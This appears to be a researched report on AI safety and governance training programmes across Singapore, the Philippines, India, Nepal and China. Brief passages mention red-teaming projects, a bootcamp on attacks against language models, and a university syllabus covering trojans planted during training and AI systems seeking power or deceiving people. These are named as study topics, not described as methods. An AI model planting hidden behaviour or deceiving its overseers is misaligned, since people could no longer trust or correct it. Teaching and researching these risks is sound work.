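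Careless selection for the four-week RECAP would have added little to the pool of skilled people AI companies can already hire, because a strong computer science student in Singapore can learn to build a transformer from free material, including ARENA's own exercises. The larger harm would have been the wasted places. If three of the 12 participants had wanted only the machine learning, a quarter of the teaching would have gone to people with no plan to use it for safety. The worry about advancing AI capabilities is more serious for longer programmes, where a mentor teaches someone to do original research.

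Filtering can also exclude serious applicants who are new to the subject. An interviewer who listens for the right vocabulary will pick someone who can talk fluently about misalignment after two years in London reading groups over an equally serious engineer in Jakarta who came across the subject last month. This matters in a region where programmes exist largely to reach people who have had no local group to join.

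### Nine days of ML4Good

ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good), one of the programmes that Leong had recommended, ran a bootcamp in Singapore three months after RECAP's planned dates, though nothing suggests that Leong's comment was the reason. ML4Good had until then run its bootcamps mainly in Europe and Latin America, and this was apparently its first in Asia. Valerie Pang of SASH coordinated it. The 14 participants came from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan, a much wider range of countries than RECAP would have had.

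Participants started at 9 am and officially finished at 7:30 pm. Before arriving, they had read the first three chapters of the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook from the French Centre for AI Safety, and the course roughly followed its order. They spent most of the first day on practical exercises. Later days mixed coding with lectures and group discussions, and some had hardly any coding. The technical part covered optimisers, transformers and agents, which are models that take actions such as running programs or browsing the web. Two visitors spoke about AI governance and founding a start-up.

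Participants spent a good part of the time on careers. Each discussed their plans with a partner, and the instructors then commented on the plans. ARENA's exercises include nothing equivalent, which is probably the clearest difference between a course that teaches skills and one that helps people decide how to use them.

Over roughly the last two days, everyone spent about ten hours on a project. A large group set up ways to hold one another to plans such as applying for fellowships or starting local groups. Others worked on governance, evaluation awareness, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). One pair tried to interpret the workings of a language model that can also process speech.

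Ten hours is enough to try out a method but hardly enough to find anything new. TARA's participants have three or four times as long, and WhiteBox's first fellows had at least 13 times as long. ML4Good makes more sense as a way to help people decide whether to go into AI safety, and it seems to have worked for at least one of the 14 participants. That person had been unsure, and learned that a beginner could start on a small project or help organise others without a master's degree or a doctorate. The same person would have been less inclined to continue if the group had been unfriendly. The organisers have not published what the other 13 did next.

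The AI Security Bootcamp, which has no known connection with SASH, was aimed at experienced security professionals. The listing *AI Security Bootcamp* describes a free seven-day course in Singapore in April 2026, with free accommodation, covering attacks on language models, the protection of data centres and some AI governance. A week is short, but participants would already know how to defend a computer network and would need to learn only what is different about AI. Leong's objection is also weaker here, since few people with a career in security would come for free lessons in machine learning.

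### The fellowship

SASH's own programme is much more advanced than ML4Good. It asked for people with a record of strong technical research who were comfortable working across cultures, so someone who had just finished ML4Good would have had little chance of getting in. RECAP would have filled part of the gap between the two. Since March 2026, Singapore residents have been able to cover similar material on Saturdays through TARA, but anyone who wants to study it full-time still has to get into ARENA in London.

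SASH would cover fellows' housing and travel, and give them a desk in its office and up to US$30,000 of computing time per project. The stipend of 5,000 Singapore dollars a month is low for the field. MATS pays the equivalent of about US$6,900 a month and also provides housing. The computing budget is generous for a small non-profit and would let a fellow repeat a large experiment several times. This matters because many results in this field seem convincing at first but don't hold up when someone reruns the experiment.

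The weekly mentoring and research managers resemble those at MATS. Kidd, who had criticised RECAP's borrowing from TARA, is an adviser. Fellows could work on technical safety, the governance of AI agents, loss of control, or policy-relevant experiments. They might produce a paper, a policy brief or a blog post.

SASH stands out for its mentors. It had confirmed academics from Oxford, Tsinghua and other universities, as well as people from Concordia AI, a safety organisation that began in Beijing, and FAR.AI, an American research group that opened a Singapore office in July 2026. Others came from the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments, and from Lucid Computing, a company working on ways to verify how AI chips are used. Several of these links come from Pluckebaum's career, which had already included Oxford and Tsinghua.

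### Why mix Chinese and Western mentors?

SASH presents the mixture as the programme's purpose. HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, a listing that reproduces SASH's description, says the fellowship trains people "who make international AI safety research cooperation possible". It lists collaboration between East and West first among three aims, ahead of good research and its use in policy.

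The clearest account of the reasoning is in a newspaper article published on the day the fellowship was due to start. In *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, Richardson and Plueckebaum (2026) respond to calls from American technology leaders for slower development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had supported placing outside auditors inside their companies. Richardson and Plueckebaum welcome this but think it insufficient, because a company that polices itself still has a commercial reason to go faster. They believe countries could slow down together if they had methods they all trusted for checking one another's promises.

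If the United States and China agreed to stop training models above a certain size for a year, each would want to know whether the other's data centres were only running existing models for customers, as claimed, or secretly training a new one. An inspector could keep a record of what a data centre says it has computed, repeat a random sample on a separate machine and check whether the results match. If the recorded work accounted for only half of the chips' capacity, the operator would have to explain how the other half was used. It is difficult to do this without showing the inspector the model or customers' private messages.

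American or Chinese engineers could design such a system alone, but the other country's government would have little reason to trust it. Both governments would be more likely to trust a method that researchers from both countries had built and tried to cheat. SASH has made a prototype for inference verification, as checking this kind of computation is known, and it attracted attention at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

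*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers the risks that joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. One such protocol would be a common format for reporting serious accidents, which both sides could agree on without handing over a model.

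SASH's research areas are wider than those two topics, so the risk depends on the project. A study of how to verify chip use fits the recommendation well, but a study of how to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities fits it badly, because the fellow would learn things that a hostile government might want. The format limits the danger somewhat, since fellows mostly write for publication and a Chinese military laboratory can read a published paper wherever its author worked.

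Singapore is a practical place to attempt this. Anthropic's work authorisation rules would exclude a typical researcher in Shanghai, while SASH asks everyone to move to a third country. However, the fellows may be less varied than the mentors. If nearly all of them came from Western universities, they might get good advice from mentors at Tsinghua and Fudan, but they would form few of the friendships with Chinese researchers their own age that the programme is meant to create.

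The fellowship was due to finish on 4 December 2026. There are no public figures yet for the number or nationalities of applicants or fellows, and the first cohort has no published research. Papers often appear months after a fellowship ends, so it is too early to judge the fellowship by its research. SASH could publish the number of fellows and their countries now. A paper with authors from both Chinese and Western institutions would be the first good sign that mixing Chinese and Western fellows had worked.

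## How are policy researchers and civil servants trained?

Governance training prepares people to write, apply or advise on rules for AI. The courses are open to law students, junior officials and researchers who have never trained a model, whereas TARA asks for strong Python skills before the first class. Participants learn the basics of how AI systems work, then study the risks, the existing laws and agencies, and the options open to a government. They usually finish by writing a policy memo or a research brief.

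Policy memos are harder to assess than code. Someone who builds a transformer incorrectly often finds out within minutes, because the program crashes or produces nonsense. A bad memo can read well, and its author may not learn what is wrong with it until an official tries to use it, which could take a year or never happen. Governance trainees therefore depend heavily on mentors who know how a particular ministry or legislature works.

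Much of the public record on this training in Southeast Asia comes from the Philippines, where demand is growing. In November 2026, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed an executive order that adopted a national framework for AI governance and created an inter-agency council to coordinate the work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). The agencies involved will need staff who understand the subject.

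### What do governments in the region lack?

The broadest study of the question is *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a joint project of AI Safety Asia (AISA) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It covers 11 countries and finds that their governments face several of the same obstacles in managing AI risk, including limited capacity, poor data and weak cybersecurity.

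The study makes ten recommendations. It advises ASEAN to make national approaches compatible without imposing identical rules, and to cooperate more on capacity building, research and catastrophic risks. It advises national governments to carry out their existing policies better, collect better data, simplify their procedures and prepare for risks from the most advanced models.

Chua and colleagues based their findings on six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025, with more than 30 participants. The Manila roundtable was a 90-minute online event, according to DOST-ASTI's invitation, *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents virtual roundtable*. The contributors included officials from Singapore, Brunei, Cambodia and Timor-Leste, who presumably know what their own offices lack. But roundtables cannot measure a skills gap, so a minister could not learn from them whether the country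 needs five people who can read a model evaluation or 500 who can buy a chatbot sensibly.

Two of the three authors also work for AISA, which runs training and so has an interest in finding a shortage. The finding is still plausible. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, a June 2026 article on the Inquirer's technology site, also concludes that ASEAN is better at defining principles than at building the public-sector skills to enforce them. It says Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste have the weakest institutions for this.

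### Twelve weeks or three days

AISA is responding to the shortage with its Governance Academy. The pilot, AISA Scholars, lasted 12 weeks and was meant for government employees and researchers early in their careers. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* (2025), a directory entry, lists its aims as helping participants do good policy research, manage risks early and make informed decisions. The full academy is also meant for mid-level and senior civil servants.

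AISA started with the Philippines and Indonesia. Both are large, which makes it easier to fill a first cohort, but neither is among the five countries with the weakest institutions. An edition for officials from Laos or Timor-Leste would be a harder test.

AISA does not appear to have published the number of scholars, their later jobs or any evaluation of the academy, and there is no public sign of a second edition. The directory still listed the academy among AISA's projects in March 2026, but that does not show it was still running.

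Most other training for officials is much shorter, and foreign governments or international bodies often help to provide it:

- In February 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, worked with Philippine agencies for four days, with support from the UK embassy. *Strengthening AI governance and ethics in the Philippines with expert training* (2025) describes the institute's programme as designed for senior policymakers and regulators.
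- APCICT (2025), a United Nations training centre, planned a three-day course with the Development Academy of the Philippines. It cited a need for skills in risk assessment, consultation and international standards for managing AI.
- Singapore hosted 21 senior officials from several regions for five days. IPOS International's *MFA x JSPP21 2025* lists data governance, intellectual property and economic growth among the subjects.
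- The London School of Economics has run sessions in the Philippines with the British Foreign Office, according to LSE's *AI governance programmes* (2026).

Senior regulators can rarely leave the office for long, so a course of three to five days may be all they can attend. In that time they can learn what an international standard requires and meet colleagues from other agencies. They would need a longer programme, such as one of 12 weeks, to research a question and get criticism on two drafts of the answer. The short courses also reach people who can already make decisions, whereas AISA's junior scholars may wait years before they can.

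### The AI Governance Accelerator

AI Safety Diliman, the group at the University of the Philippines, runs a ten-week programme called the AI Governance Accelerator. Applications for the first cohort closed on 8 February 2026. Students and people early in their careers could apply without AI experience, but they had to be comfortable with technical material.

Participants in AI Safety Diliman's programme began with weekly seminars, discussions and set readings on how AI works, how to assess its risks and how governments or companies might intervene. They then worked in teams, with mentors, on a question about the Philippines. The organisation does not appear to have published how many people applied or took part.

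AI Safety Diliman's *AI Governance Accelerator Project Demo Day* lists nine projects for a demo day scheduled for 24 May 2026 in Quezon City, grouped under three themes. The first theme, law and policy, includes projects on Philippine AI bills, an AI bill of rights and trends across ASEAN. The second is education and work, where two teams studied the Department of Education's plans for AI. The third covers AI in the courts, the science department's national AI strategy and the political behaviour of chatbots.

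The chatbot project was the closest to technical safety work. The team used the impeachment of Vice-President Sara Duterte to test whether language models took sides, avoided the subject or changed their answers depending on the wording and language of the question. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), a preview of the event, gives no results. The team would have to ask each question repeatedly in identical words to separate random variation from a real difference between English and Filipino answers.

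Another team held workshops with employees in outsourcing, the industry of call centres and back offices that serves foreign companies. The team wanted to learn how AI was changing the employees' workflows, targets and monitoring, and to base governance proposals on their answers.

Manila Bulletin names Kairos, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and AI Safety Network as backers. Kairos is a non-profit that supports new AI safety groups. BERI is also AI Safety Diliman's fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and administers donations for the group. The course focuses on Philippine problems, but some of its support comes from the American AI safety community.

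### Who runs it?

Safe AI Philippines (SAIPH) also describes the accelerator as its own, although the demo day page credits it to AI Safety Diliman. *Building compute governance capacity for the Philippines Pax Silica hub*, a funding proposal SAIPH wrote with a youth policy group, presents career accelerators as SAIPH's main activity and cites their graduates' achievements.

Two of the four SAIPH members named in the proposal have links to AI Safety Diliman. Lexley Villasis is its president, and Danielle Castillo spoke at its introductory talk. SAIPH is therefore probably either a new name for the Diliman group or a national organisation that grew out of it. Neither has publicly announced a merger or a change of name, but it would be wrong to count their graduates as two separate groups.

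AI4PH, or AI for the Philippines, is a policy advisory group that works on AI governance, critical infrastructure and the effects of AI on jobs. Jan Llenzl Dagohoy helps lead it and also co-founded SAIPH, according to the UP Intelligent Systems Center's *Making the case for working on AI safety and governance*.

SAIPH's leaders already have some access to lawmakers. The organisation is one of ten civil society groups advising the House of Representatives working group on a proposed AI Development and Regulation Act. At a meeting in July 2026, SAIPH proposed a public institute to audit AI systems and set standards, along with protection for employees who report dangers at companies that use AI. A University of the Philippines team presented its own brief at the same meeting, based on a forum with 138 participants, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House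 of Representatives*.

### From the classroom to House Resolution 971

The best-known example of a graduate's influence is Yanro Ferrer, a member of the accelerator's first cohort who worked as a legislative researcher in the House. Supporters credit Ferrer with bringing the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time, through House Resolution 971. The resolution called for safety standards and for ways to assess and oversee AI risks. Safe AI Philippines makes the same claim without naming the fellow or the resolution.

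The training could have caused this only if it came before House Resolution 971 was filed, and the public accounts of the achievement give no filing date. The resolution's number gives a rough idea of the timing. The Post's *Solon seeks to recognize TESDA as key institution* reported on 22 February 2026 that a congressman had filed House Resolution 498. If the House numbers its resolutions in order, Resolution 971 came later, with 472 others in between.

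Ferrer's resolution, number 971, most likely dates from between late February and September 2026, during the course or after it. The current Congress opened in late July 2025 and took at most seven months to reach number 498. At that pace it would have reached 971 around the beginning of September 2026. The date would be earlier if the congressman filed number 498 weeks before the newspaper reported it, as he may have.

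The evidence therefore shows only that the training could have given Ferrer the phrase. Ferrer may have had the House job before joining the accelerator, in which case the accelerator did not provide the access. Someone who applies for a course on AI governance has probably already read about catastrophic risk. An earlier draft of the resolution, or Ferrer's account of where the wording came from, would help settle the matter.

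The phrase in Resolution 971 may well have been new, but Congress was already considering serious AI risks before the first cohort started. *HB 00057*, a Philippine House of Representatives bill for a national AI code, would set up an AI safety research fund and allow moratoriums on emerging threats. Policy Observatory, a site that tracks legislation, lists it as pending since 29 July 2025. A resolution is also weaker than a bill, because it can state the House's position or request an inquiry but cannot impose safety standards on companies.

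Ferrer's newspaper articles are a clearer result of the course. One demo day project was about how an AI bill of rights could work in the Philippines, and in August 2026 the *Manila Bulletin* published an article with the same title, *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026). Ferrer and Tupaz examine two bills that would give Filipinos five rights, including the rights to know about AI systems and to obtain a remedy. They support the rights but object that the bills lack ways to enforce them, in a country where many well-written laws go unenforced.

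The course very probably helped produce this article, because it gave participants mentors, a team and a deadline. Nobody has shown that the article changed either bill.

### Should an importer train technical researchers?

Ferrer (2026) argues in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* that Congress is copying European rules designed for places that develop advanced AI. The Philippines mostly uses systems that others have built, and the harm comes from how people use them. Ferrer's examples are political deepfakes and the threat to an outsourcing industry that employed 1.57 million people in 2023.

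Before the accelerator made this argument, *Reimagining Governance in the Age of AI* (2025), a presentation by the Philippine law firm Gorriceta Africa Cauton & Saavedra, had described the Philippines as an importer and consumer of AI with little direct legal relationship to the leading developers. If a chatbot harms someone in Cebu, the government may have more power over the local bank that installed it than over the Californian company that trained it. That is a good reason to train lawyers and officials who know procurement, banking rules and consumer law. They are also more likely to stay, because knowledge of Philippine procedure is worth little in San Francisco, where a good machine-learning engineer can earn far more than at home.

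An importer still needs people who understand the technology, as Safe AI Philippines' work on chip controls illustrates. The Philippines is negotiating to host a hub for Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, and the proposal warns that smugglers could use the country to divert advanced chips. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends partly on a score based on a chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, a very precise form of calculation used in scientific computing:

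score = 0.3 × trillions of 64-bit operations per second.

Controls begin at a score of 70. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and scores about 20. The newer B200 is several times more capable for AI, but the rule ranks it as less worth controlling. It scores only about 12 because its designers gave up some 64-bit speed to make it faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI uses.

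A lawyer without technical help could easily miss this, and the proposal may also need another check because it compares single chips, which companies often install in servers of eight. If the licensing office adds up the chips in a machine, a server with eight H100s would score about 160, well above the limit. Someone has to read both the regulation and the chip's specifications to find out how large the loophole is. SAIPH asked for $10,000 to $50,000 to audit these rules and brief officials, but its funding page showed no bids from donors.

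The auditing institute that SAIPH proposed to the House would also need staff who can test models, and ten weeks of seminars and memos will not teach people to do that. Without such staff, the government would have to accept a foreign developer's test results, which may not cover Filipino.

The Philippines' own needs therefore justify training many people in governance and a smaller number as testers, with enough shared vocabulary for each group to spot the other's mistakes. Those needs are a weaker reason to train specialists in mechanistic interpretability, as WhiteBox did in Manila. Such research may help everyone who uses AI, including Filipinos, but very little of the benefit depends on doing it in the Philippines, so international donors have more reason to pay for it than the Philippine government does.

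## How do India and Nepal find and train safety researchers?

In India, small organisations with links to London and Berkeley have looked for a few strong researchers, while universities and the government teach a broader version of the subject to thousands. Impact Academy offered to place scientists and engineers with safety organisations abroad, and incubated Axiom Futures, which set up a research fellowship in Bangalore. AI Safety India, a volunteer group, announced a free online course for beginners. The largest programme by far is *Responsible & Safe AI Systems*, a university course by Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar that students can count towards their degrees.

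| Programme | Format | Dates | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship | 3–6 months, full-time, with a host organisation | Applications closed 31 December 2024 | Not published |
| Axiom Futures' pilot fellowship | 2 months, full-time, in Bangalore | From June 2024 | Not published |
| Axiom Futures' careers course | 8–10 weeks, online | June–August 2024 (planned) | Not published |
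| AI Safety India's course | 10 weeks, online | June–August 2025 (planned) | Target of more than 100 |
| *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* | 12 weeks, online, with an exam in person | July–October 2024 | 11,880 enrolled |

### Recruiting for hosts abroad

Impact Academy's fellowship was open to people from any country who were nearly ready for a research job. Fellows would work inside a host organisation, and Impact Academy would cover their salary, living expenses and research costs. The hosts included the UK's AI safety institute, FAR.AI, the British company Conjecture and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. andpurpose.world's listing of the scheme, *Call for Grant Applications*, also includes Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each fellow would agree a start date with the host, so fellows would not all start together.

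Impact Academy's programme was closer to a recruitment agency than a school. It promised $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate and sought advisers to help it spot talent. It offered fellows some mentoring, coaching calls and introductory material, but the hosts would presumably do most of the research supervision. This avoids the shortage of senior researchers in Asia, because fellows move to where senior researchers work, but it limits the number of fellows, since each host can supervise only a few newcomers at a time.

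Placements depended on visas. Fellows whose visas were late could start in a shared office at one of the field's hubs, but Impact Academy promised nothing similar to fellows whose visa applications failed. Fellows who did well would have a chance to stay on with their host full-time. Impact Academy does not appear to have published how many people it placed or what they did afterwards, and there is no public sign of a later round.

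The Bangalore pilot let advanced students and working professionals do research in India. Each spent two months on a technical project with a mentor from a safety organisation. Axiom Futures gave them a stipend, housing, a desk and a paid week in London. A week abroad takes far less leave than a season at MATS, but it still lets fellows meet people who might later hire or recommend them. The pilot's research manager was an engineer at FAR.AI who had studied at IIT Bombay, one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's leading public engineering universities. FAR.AI was also one of Impact Academy's hosts, so a good fellow in Bangalore could plausibly have gone on to a placement there, though nobody has reported whether any did.

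The careers course was for people at an earlier stage, mainly Indians at home and abroad. Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* invited students and young professionals in law, economics and policy as well as science, and keen high-school pupils. Participants would work through one module a week and discuss it in a seminar, and some would also do a project. Axiom Futures later described both the fellowship and the course as running, so both very probably took place. It seems to have published no results from either, and no plans beyond 2025.

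### What happened to AI Safety India's course?

AI Safety India planned to take people from beginner to published researcher in three phases. The first was the online course. The second would be an in-person research fellowship in India, similar to MATS and ARENA, and in the third participants would write and submit papers.

AI Safety India opened applications on 28 April 2025 with *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1)* (2025) and closed them 12 days later. According to the fuller schedule in its *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program)*, applicants would hear the result by the day of the deadline. That left hardly any time for selection, so the course was close to open enrolment, which is reasonable for beginners. Participants would study for six to ten hours a week in groups of five to ten, spending eight weeks on lessons and exercises and two on a project.

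AI Safety India's course organisers thought that most introductory courses taught theory without practice, so they added weekly coding to material from the *AI Safety Atlas*, the textbook that ML4Good uses. In their funding request, *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, they asked for at least $6,710, or $34,210 if donors also wanted to pay the staff. Nearly all of the smaller budget was for software, including subscriptions to two video-call services.

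The funding request raised no money. Volunteers could still have taught the course with free versions of the same tools, and AI Safety India wrote that it already had good participants and experienced facilitators, so the first phase may have run in some form. But the group does not appear to have published a list of participants, a final project or a report, and there is no sign that the second or third phase has begun. The second would be much harder to run without funding, since it needs rooms, housing and mentors who can supervise research. The programme director, Aditya Raj, had taught introductory courses to about 20 people at a time.

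Even a full course would have lost many of its participants. Raj had taught for AI Safety Collab, which gives local groups a ready-made course. It reported that 63% of participants completed its earlier rounds. TARA's completion rate was higher, at 90%, but it selected its participants, took a deposit and had them meet in person. From 2026, people in India who finished a course and wanted more technical training could apply to TARA.

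A student group can offer the same kind of introduction on campus. AI Safety Fundamentals' *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* describes weekly reading groups on BlueDot Impact's course, along with guest lectures, hackathons, career advice and dinners, all open to any student at the university. The IITs admit undergraduates through a highly competitive exam, so the organisers already had strong candidates on campus without setting their own puzzles.

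### A safety course with 11,880 students

*Responsible & Safe AI Systems* ran on NPTEL, India's national online platform for university courses. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru of IIIT Hyderabad and Balaraman Ravindran and Arun Rajkumar of IIT Madras taught it. In 2024, 11,880 people enrolled and 5,114 (43%) of them registered for the exam, nearly 70 times TARA's intake in early 2026.

The syllabus covers much more than preventing serious harm. Students begin with the risks, from biased or toxic output to misuse and loss of human control over AI. They learn how attackers fool image classifiers, language models and programs that play the board game Go better than any human. Weeks 3 and 4 cover trojans (hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training) and mechanistic interpretability, including criticism of its value for safety. After two weeks on privacy and fairness, students study auditing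 and the law, then return to why an advanced system might seek power or deceive people. The last four weeks cover uses of AI in law, health and education, and include panels and recorded discussions of papers.

A student who completes all this should understand what the field is about, but two weeks is too short to learn to do interpretability research, for which WhiteBox allowed five months.

The course does have one thing that the bootcamps lack, a marked exam under supervision. It is optional and costs 1,000 rupees (about $12). The final score is

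score = assignments (out of 25) + exam (out of 75),

where the assignments mark is the average of the best eight out of 12. To earn a certificate, a student needs at least 10 for the assignments and at least 30 in the exam. Someone with perfect assignments and 29 in the exam would fail with 54 points, while someone with 10 and 30 would pass with 40. The rule stops people from passing on homework that a friend or a chatbot did for them. Kumaraguru and colleagues do not give the number who passed.

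Many of the students probably took the course for its three credits. *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIML* (2026), from the engineering college SIT, lists it as an elective for final-year AI students, next to ethical hacking and GPU programming. Chris Leong's objection to RECAP, that a free course attracts people who care little about safety, applies even more strongly here. But an extra student in an online course costs almost nothing and does not take anyone else's place. If one in a hundred of those who registered for the exam went on to try safety research, that would be 51 people, more than the first cohorts of WhiteBox and TARA and the ML4Good camp in Singapore combined. Nobody seems to have tracked what the students did afterwards, so the true share could be well below that.

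Ravindran also heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, where students can continue in the field after the lectures. CeRAI's *Safe-Ai* lists a summer school on responsible and safe AI, run with the computing society ACM India, and research on safer reinforcement learning. In one project, researchers studied whether language models are accurate and fair enough for Indian legal work. A laboratory in London would be unlikely to start this kind of AI assurance project. IIT Madras' *Responsible AI* offered managers a two-week certificate in October 2024 for 20,000 rupees plus tax.

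### An institute made of many small ones

The Indian government has also promised training, through its own AI safety institute. *India Takes the Lead* (2025), from the government's AI programme, IndiaAI, announced in January that the institute would have a small hub, with universities and companies doing projects around it. In May, IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners, and it later extended the deadline to 9 July. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute would divide the work among the cells by expertise.

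One of the institute's four tasks is to lead training and awareness programmes for "key stakeholders". That could include anything from three years of training a doctoral student to test models to an afternoon talk for officials. According to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants, capacity building is one of seven areas in which partners would contribute. IndiaAI does not appear to have published how many people the institute or its partners have trained.

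Using existing universities is practical because a cell at an IIT already has professors, computers and students, but a trainee's experience would depend on which cell they joined. It is also unclear whether anyone at the centre tests advanced models. In March 2026 New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described the institute as working to build safety, security and trust among universities, start-ups, industry and government. Yet that October, 20 months after the government had announced the institute, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, called for India to set one up. The two articles could both be accurate if the institute has so far been more of a network than a laboratory.

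Government research grants may train more people than the institute's courses do, since young researchers learn a great deal by working on a professor's project. IndiaAI received more than 400 proposals in its second round of safety grants and chose five, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts*. The winners worked on detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and testing AI systems for security flaws. Even if only one in ten proposals was good, the programme turned away about 35 good ones. Private universities are also building research groups. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham has an AI safety research lab in Kerala and planned for about 150 guests in person and 300 online at its *Safe AI for the Global South* (2025), a one-day event before the national summit.

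### Did the Delhi summit set frontier risks aside?

India hosted that summit, the India AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was a chance to commit money to safety training, but none of the results Ravindran lists in the Carnegie India podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) is a training scheme.

The closest is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of benchmarks, test procedures and good practice for countries with little money or data. A trainee in Hyderabad could use it to find a gap, such as a missing safety test in Telugu, and fill that gap as a first project. But governments did not provide enough money to develop new tests, so the Commons will start by gathering what others have made. Ravindran's working group also wrote a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. The group wanted the note to cover capacity building as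 well as regulation, but it does not require anyone to provide training. Research institutes and civil society groups also launched a research network for the Global South at the summit, without official government backing.

Critics, especially in the Western press, accused India of dropping the subject of the first summit at Bletchley Park, the risks from the most advanced models. Ravindran replied that more than 60% of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That category is wide enough to include a session on giving farmers access to chatbots, so the figure doesn't measure how much time delegates spent on loss of control or misuse.

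Ravindran also argued that, in a country where AI could improve basic health care, schools and public services, it is wrong to open the conversation with a tiny chance of extinction. He counts job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots as safety problems too, and does not think researchers should wait for an answer on existential risk before studying them. He was defending the summit's emphasis more than denying that it had changed. His point about how to persuade an audience is fair, but it does not show how large the extreme risks are, and the 0.0001% figure he used was an illustration that was not based on any estimate.

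Ravindran does not dismiss frontier risks. By June 2026, models could find and exploit software flaws on their own, which he and Singh discussed at length. Ravindran said it would be alarming if countries were complacent, and urged India to use the same models quickly to repair its own software, though he noted that it had to rely on foreign models to do so. The NPTEL course he helps teach covers power-seeking and deception by AI, and has introduced thousands of Indian students to these ideas.

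Ravindran's views still matter for training because he led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. Asked whether the next dollar should go to alignment, interpretability or governance, he chose governance. That fits a country that, like the Philippines, mostly uses other people's models. But he also wants India to try to join the United States and China in building the most capable models. If India succeeded, it would need its own alignment and interpretability researchers, who take years to train.

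### How a programme starts in Kathmandu

Nepal has no AI safety institute and, until recently, had no safety group. ICT Frame's *First AI Safety Meet-Up Nepal* (2025) reports that more than 60 people came to the country's first AI safety meeting, in Kathmandu on 23 August 2025. BlueDot Impact organised it with a local group of AI enthusiasts. Valerie Pang of the Singapore AI Safety Hub spoke by video. A former government secretary gave the main talk, on AI governance, and Nepal's first computer operator recalled processing the census on an IBM mainframe 55 years earlier. Because the programme was so varied, the turnout is better evidence of interest in AI than of interest in preventing disasters.

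A new group, AI Safety Nepal, held its opening event in May 2026, with a talk by a speaker from Safe AI Germany followed by small-group discussions. More than 70 people applied within a week, and the organisers chose 50. Over 85% said they would be interested in a longer fellowship, which is at least 43 people if all 50 answered. Expressing interest is much easier than attending for five weeks, but the organisers had at least tested demand before asking for money.

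They then proposed the country's first AI safety fellowship, with five weeks of in-person discussion. Participants would read the *AI Safety Atlas* in groups of five, hear guest lectures and finish with a technical or policy project. The three to five best projects would get another three months of mentoring and computing time. AI Safety Nepal put the cost at $5,527 for the five weeks and $5,500 for the mentoring, or $1,100 to about $1,800 per mentored project. The organisers hope that graduates will go on to programmes such as SPAR and MATS, or advise on policy in Nepal.

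Almost everything specific to AI safety in this plan comes from abroad, including the textbook and probably many of the guest lecturers. At least three of the five organisers learned the subject through BlueDot's online courses. Nepal already had a small machine-learning community. Two organisers work at a Nepali research institute for applied mathematics and informatics, and one of them, Tripti Sharma, led the country's seventh annual AI school. Sharma is now studying subliminal learning, the effect that Anthropic's fellows demonstrated using a model's preference for owls. Nepal therefore lacked a local field in the sense that people could already train a model but had nobody nearby to discuss safety with.

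Finding mentors will be harder than finding participants. The organisers promise experienced facilitators, but they themselves have worked mostly in machine learning and engineering and have done only a little safety research. By the time the group was raising money, Tzu Kit Chan, an outside supporter, had spent six hours mentoring its founder, Yunika Bajracharya. That helps an organiser, but a research project needs weekly mentoring.

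Sending people abroad to learn is expensive. Anju Chhetri, another of the organisers, went to a summer school on AI alignment in Prague in July 2026. Travel, insurance and the visa cost 248,832 Nepali rupees, very roughly $1,700, according to Chhetri's *Travel grant to attend HAAISS Prague 2026*. A fifth or so of that was for changing a flight because the visa came late. About three such trips would cost as much as the whole five-week fellowship in Kathmandu.

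In July 2026 the fellowship had no bids from donors. AI Safety Nepal later received some pledges but was still $8,118 short. If its goal was the full $11,027, donors had pledged about $2,900, which would cover roughly half the cost of the five weeks and none of the mentoring.

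## How does China train safety researchers?

Most Chinese safety researchers seem to learn the work over several years in a university group or a state-backed institute. Short independent courses play a smaller part than in Manila or Singapore. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, identified 28 key research groups in its July 2026 report on the field. Universities host 20 of them, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

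Those figures show where researchers publish but not how they entered the field, and someone in one of the 20 groups may well have started with a reading group. But an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026 formed a similar impression. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he reports that China lacks the non-profit sector that the Western field grew out of, and that professors and their students do the equivalent work. He did not name the people he met, so listeners cannot tell how many groups he saw.

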